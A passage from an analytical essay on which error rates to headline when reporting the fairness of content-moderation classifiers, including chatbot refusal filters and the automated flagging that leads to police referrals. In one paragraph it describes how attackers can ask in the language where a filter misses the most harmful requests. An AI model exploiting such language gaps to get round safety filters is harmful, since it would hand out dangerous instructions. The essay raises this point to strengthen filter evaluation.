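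| Implied threshold | 40% | 35% | 12.5% |
| "Harmful" labels that experts overturned | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| "Benign" labels that experts overturned | 0 of 400 | 0 of 400 | 0 of 400 |

The example has no scores, so the implied thresholds here come from the error rates and the two-bell-curve method. An operator with scores should estimate these implied thresholds from posts near the threshold, or publish a calibration curve for each language.

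The full table shows that X is the better model. The two models have the same results in language A and miss the same number of harmful posts in B, but X wrongly removes 375 fewer of B's posts. Nobody is better off under Y, even though Y has equal error rates and X does not. A headline that gave only the gap between languages would favour Y, so the headline should give each group's rate, starting with the highest.

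Even if the label check finds no mistakes among 400 "benign" labels, the error rate could still be nearly 1%, which would mean about 90 harmful posts among the 9,500 that annotators called benign in language B. If the model had missed all 90, its false negative rate there would be 32% instead of 20%. The same label error rate in language A would raise the false negative rate only to 23%, so label checks need to be largest where harmful content is rarest.

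The people checking also need to see what the original moderators saw. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), annotators judged some replies without the thread they belonged to. The researchers give this as one reason annotators sometimes called a post safe when Bluesky had labelled it.

### Which figure to put first

The table can be the same for every use of a model, but the headline shouldn't be.

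| What a flag leads to | Headline | Best alternative | Warning to print beside the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic removal | False positive rate, by language, dialect or author | Implied threshold | Most removals in a group may be wrong even if this rate is low |
| Human review | False negative rate, by people attacked | Precision | Reviewers may be spending most of their time on harmless posts |
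| A chatbot's refusal | False positive rate, by language and people mentioned | Highest false negative rate in any language | A filter that blocks nothing scores 0% |
| A report to the police | Precision after human review | False positive rate | Innocent people in one group may face a much higher risk of a report |

With automatic removal, a wrong flag silences someone before any moderator looks at the post. The false positive rate measures that risk directly. The implied threshold is probably the better test of whether the operator treated the groups alike, and in the example it reveals model Y's strictness towards language B. But it can miss large mistakes far from the threshold, which are among those users most need to know about.

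When flags go to human reviewers, a wrong flag mostly costs a few minutes of their time, while a missed post may never get a second look. The Bluesky study shows how badly a precision headline can mislead here. Annotators judged 27 posts unsafe in a random sample of 1,000. Bluesky's moderation service had labelled six of them and none of the safe posts, so its precision was 100% and its false negative rate was 78%. (With only six labels, the true precision could also be as low as 61%.)

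Precision would be the better headline rate if reviewers were very scarce, because it determines how much abuse they find per hour. It also affects how much reviewers trust the flags, so the operator should give them the precision figures even if the public report leads with another rate.

A chatbot's filter can refuse a harmless request because of its language or the people it mentions. The false positive rate is the natural main metric for this problem. Precision is a poor choice because attackers can change it. Someone who sends a thousand obvious bomb-making requests in Swahili raises the filter's precision in Swahili, even though the filter still refuses just as many harmless requests from ordinary Swahili speakers.

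The argument for putting the highest false negative rate first is that attackers can choose their language. If a filter misses 5% of requests for weapons instructions in English and 40% in Swahili, anyone with a translation tool can ask in Swahili, so the worst language limits how well the filter protects everyone. This argument seems decisive for instructions that could help someone kill many people. It is much less persuasive for insults or sexual content, since the person asking gains little from translating the request.

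### When a flag can lead to the police

Chatbot companies now report some users to the police. *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (虎嗅网, 2026) describes a former Goldman Sachs analyst who typed threats to kill his ex-girlfriend into ChatGPT. OpenAI's automatic system flagged the conversations, human reviewers read them, and the company reported him to the FBI, which passed the records to the county sheriff. Detectives compared the records with text messages he had sent her and arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas.

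Credible threats are so rare that even with a tiny false positive rate, most reports can be wrong. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a credible threat, and a model misses 20% of threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. In ten million conversations, it flags 80 of the 100 real threats and about 10,000 harmless conversations. If reviewers forward 95% of the flagged threats and 1% of the flagged harmless conversations, the police receive 76 correct reports and 100 wrong ones. The false positive rate for the whole process is only 0.001%, but most of the people reported are innocent. In a group where threats are half as common and the error rates are the same, precision (the share of reports that are correct) falls from 43% to 28%.

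That is the argument for leading with precision, measured after human review. Precision is also easier to measure by group, because the company only needs to know the group of the people it reported, not of all its users. When a detection leads to a report, the same applies to detectors of child sexual abuse material, such as the tool OpenAI announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* in November 2026.

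The argument for reporting the false positive rate is the one ProPublica made about COMPAS. Precision could be 95% in two groups while innocent members of one were five times as likely to be reported to the police. In a community that the police already watch closely, this disparity may well be the greater injustice. A company that can estimate how many users each group has should publish wrong reports per million users for each group, alongside precision.

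Whichever rate comes first, someone has to decide which reports were right. Charges and convictions are poor labels, because the police may pursue one group's cases harder than another's. It would be better for independent reviewers to judge the original conversations without knowing the user's group.

Current reporting falls well short of this. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for judging the number (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That total could include 10 wrong referrals or 110. The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*), and it would be useful to include precision after review. Results by group would need several quarters of data, because small counts give imprecise estimates. If 4 of 40 referrals from one group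 were wrong, the 95% interval for that group's error rate would run from 4% to 23%.

### True summaries that mislead

The maker of model X could truthfully advertise that four in five posts it removes break the rules, whichever language they are in. This claim omits the false positive rate, but a reader who also knows that the platform removes 20% of posts in language A and 5% in language B can find the problem. A fifth of those removals are wrong, so the platform wrongly removes 4% of all posts in A and 1% of all posts in B. Dividing these figures by the share of posts that are benign in each language gives false positive rates of 5% in A and 1.05% in B.

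The maker of model Y could write: "We remove the same small share of harmless posts in both languages, and catch 80% of abuse in each." The missing figure is precision. Even without a base rate for each language, a reader can calculate the base rate at which half the flags would be wrong:

Break-even base rate = FPR / (FPR + 1 − FNR)

For model Y this is 0.05 / 0.85, or 5.9%. In any language where less than 5.9% of posts are harmful, most removals are mistakes. Tonneau and colleagues found hate speech rates below 1% in all eight languages they studied, so most removals by a hate speech filter with these error rates would be mistakes in all eight.

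Misleading summaries also appear in research papers, presumably by accident. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested a classifier on 4,000 comments from Civil Comments and counted 118 false positives and 120 false negatives. The paper concludes from these similar totals that the model is not biased towards either over-flagging or under-detecting. But its error table also shows that the model passed 3,566 benign comments and flagged 196 toxic ones. The false positive rate is therefore 3.2% (118 of 3,684 benign comments), and the false negative rate is 38% (120 of 316 toxic comments). The similar totals show only that the model flagged about as many comments as there were toxic ones. Readers can work this out because the paper printed all four counts.

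### Testing a two-point rule

arc42, a project that publishes templates for documenting software, offers a sample requirement for content moderation systems. It limits the gap in false positive rates and the gap in false negative rates to 2.0 percentage points between any two language or dialect groups. Model Y passes with two gaps of zero. Model X fails because its false positive rates differ by 3.95 points, although it is at least as good as Y for every user.

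The full requirement also says that a fix must not worsen any group's precision or recall by more than three points. An operator who already has model X therefore can't switch to Y, because the switch would cut precision in language B from 80% to 45.7%. The same clause blocks a worse remedy, which is to raise both thresholds until the model misses about 30% of abuse in each language. If scores follow the two bell curves, that would bring the false positive rates within two points of each other. It is good that the operator has to build a better model instead, but an operator who starts with model Y passes the limits on error rates and has no reason to build X.

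A further clause requires macro-F1 to be within three points across languages. In the random samples, it is 87.5 in language A, and in language B it is 89.5 for model X and 77.5 for model Y. X therefore passes this clause and Y fails it, but neither model meets the whole requirement. Both models pass this clause on a benchmark where half the posts in each language are harmful. Under the requirement, test data must be both "balanced" and "representative", but if "balanced" means half harmful, no dataset can be both when base rates are 20% and 5%.

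A better model could meet all these limits on the random samples with false negative rates of 20% in both languages and false positive rates of 2% in A and 0.5% in B. Harmless posts in A would still be four times as likely to be removed as those in B. For rare harms, nearly any reasonably precise model would pass the false positive limit.

The sample requirement also doesn't account for sampling error. If a model truly misses 20% of harmful posts in both languages and is tested on 400 harmful posts in each, chance alone would push the measured gap above two points nearly half the time. Even with the 10,000 posts per language in the completed report, the interval for model Y's false negative gap is 3.9 points either way, so a three-outcome test would return "not enough data". Narrowing the interval to two points either way would take about 3,100 harmful posts in each language, and finding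 them in language B would require reading more than 61,000 posts.

The rule would work better with a limit on the ratio between groups' error rates, a maximum error rate for each group, and uncertainty intervals. Evaluators should also compare a failing model with its proposed replacement, group by group, before recommending the change.

### Objections to publishing all of this

A long table could let people pick whichever figure suits them. Meding and Hagendorff (2023) show how easy this is in *Fairness Hacking*. On American medical survey data, a model appeared biased against white people on 4 of 12 fairness metrics and against Black people on the other 8. They say reporting every metric may be wrong because the results can contradict each other, and that evaluators should report only the metrics they can justify. They also give the opposite argument, that showing all the metrics helps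 reveal hidden moral assumptions.

The second argument is stronger for an error table. Cherry-picking works when readers can't see the figures left out, and a complete table lets anyone check a selective claim. The evaluator still has to name the headline measure before testing. Otherwise, the maker of model X could look at the results and then choose precision because the model scored well on it.

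A company that publishes everything can still manipulate the results by choosing which groups to test. In the same survey data, the gap in equal opportunity between Black and white people was 12.1 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After a correction for testing 134 attributes, the interval included zero. A company could therefore hide a real gap by adding dozens of irrelevant groups. Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing the groups before the analysis and registering the plan publicly, and both precautions seem necessary.

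Published base rates can also stigmatise a group. A newspaper could use the completed table to report that speakers of language A are four times as abusive as speakers of B. Deleting the base rate wouldn't help, since readers can calculate it from the three error rates, or from two of them and the share of posts flagged. For language B under model Y, the flag rate of 8.75% equals 0.8p + 0.05(1 − p), so the base rate p is 5%.

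The evaluator can reduce the risk by reporting how many people wrote the harmful posts. If 50 accounts wrote most of the 2,000 harmful posts in language A, the base rate is weak evidence about the language's other speakers. If the risk is serious, the evaluator could publish error rates from a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign posts in each group, and give the real base rates and precision only to an independent auditor. The public would not see the precision figures, so the published version should include the break-even base rate. When the groups are the people being attacked, publication is easier to defend, because a high base rate shows how much abuse they receive.

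Publishing thresholds does little to help people evade the filter, though operators may object that it does. A raw threshold of 0.5 is of little use to someone who can't see the scores, and a determined evader can learn more by posting variations and watching which ones stay up. If the model's weights are public, anyone can already run it. False negative rates by language are more sensitive, because attackers can use them to find where the filter is weakest. For weapons instructions, the operator could publish the highest rate without naming the language, give the full list to an auditor, and name the language once the fault is fixed.

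The most difficult objection is that collecting data on groups may be illegal or dangerous. Bakalar and colleagues say that unresolved conflicts between privacy and fairness sometimes left them without the data to analyse certain groups. A database of gay users could leak, or a government could demand it. Evaluators can fill in much of the table without such a database, because they can use the text alone to sort posts by language, dialect or the people mentioned.

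When groups are defined by who wrote the post, an outside research body could ask volunteers to describe themselves and then test the model on their posts. Volunteers may not be typical, but self-description avoids most of the errors of guessing who belongs to which group. Mitchell and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to published results so that nobody can identify an individual. This works well for large groups, but for a group with 12 benign items and 2 wrong flags, enough noise to protect anyone would make the rate meaningless. If no safe method exists, the evaluator should keep the row in the table, mark it "not measured" and give the reason, so that readers don't mistake missing data for a clean result.
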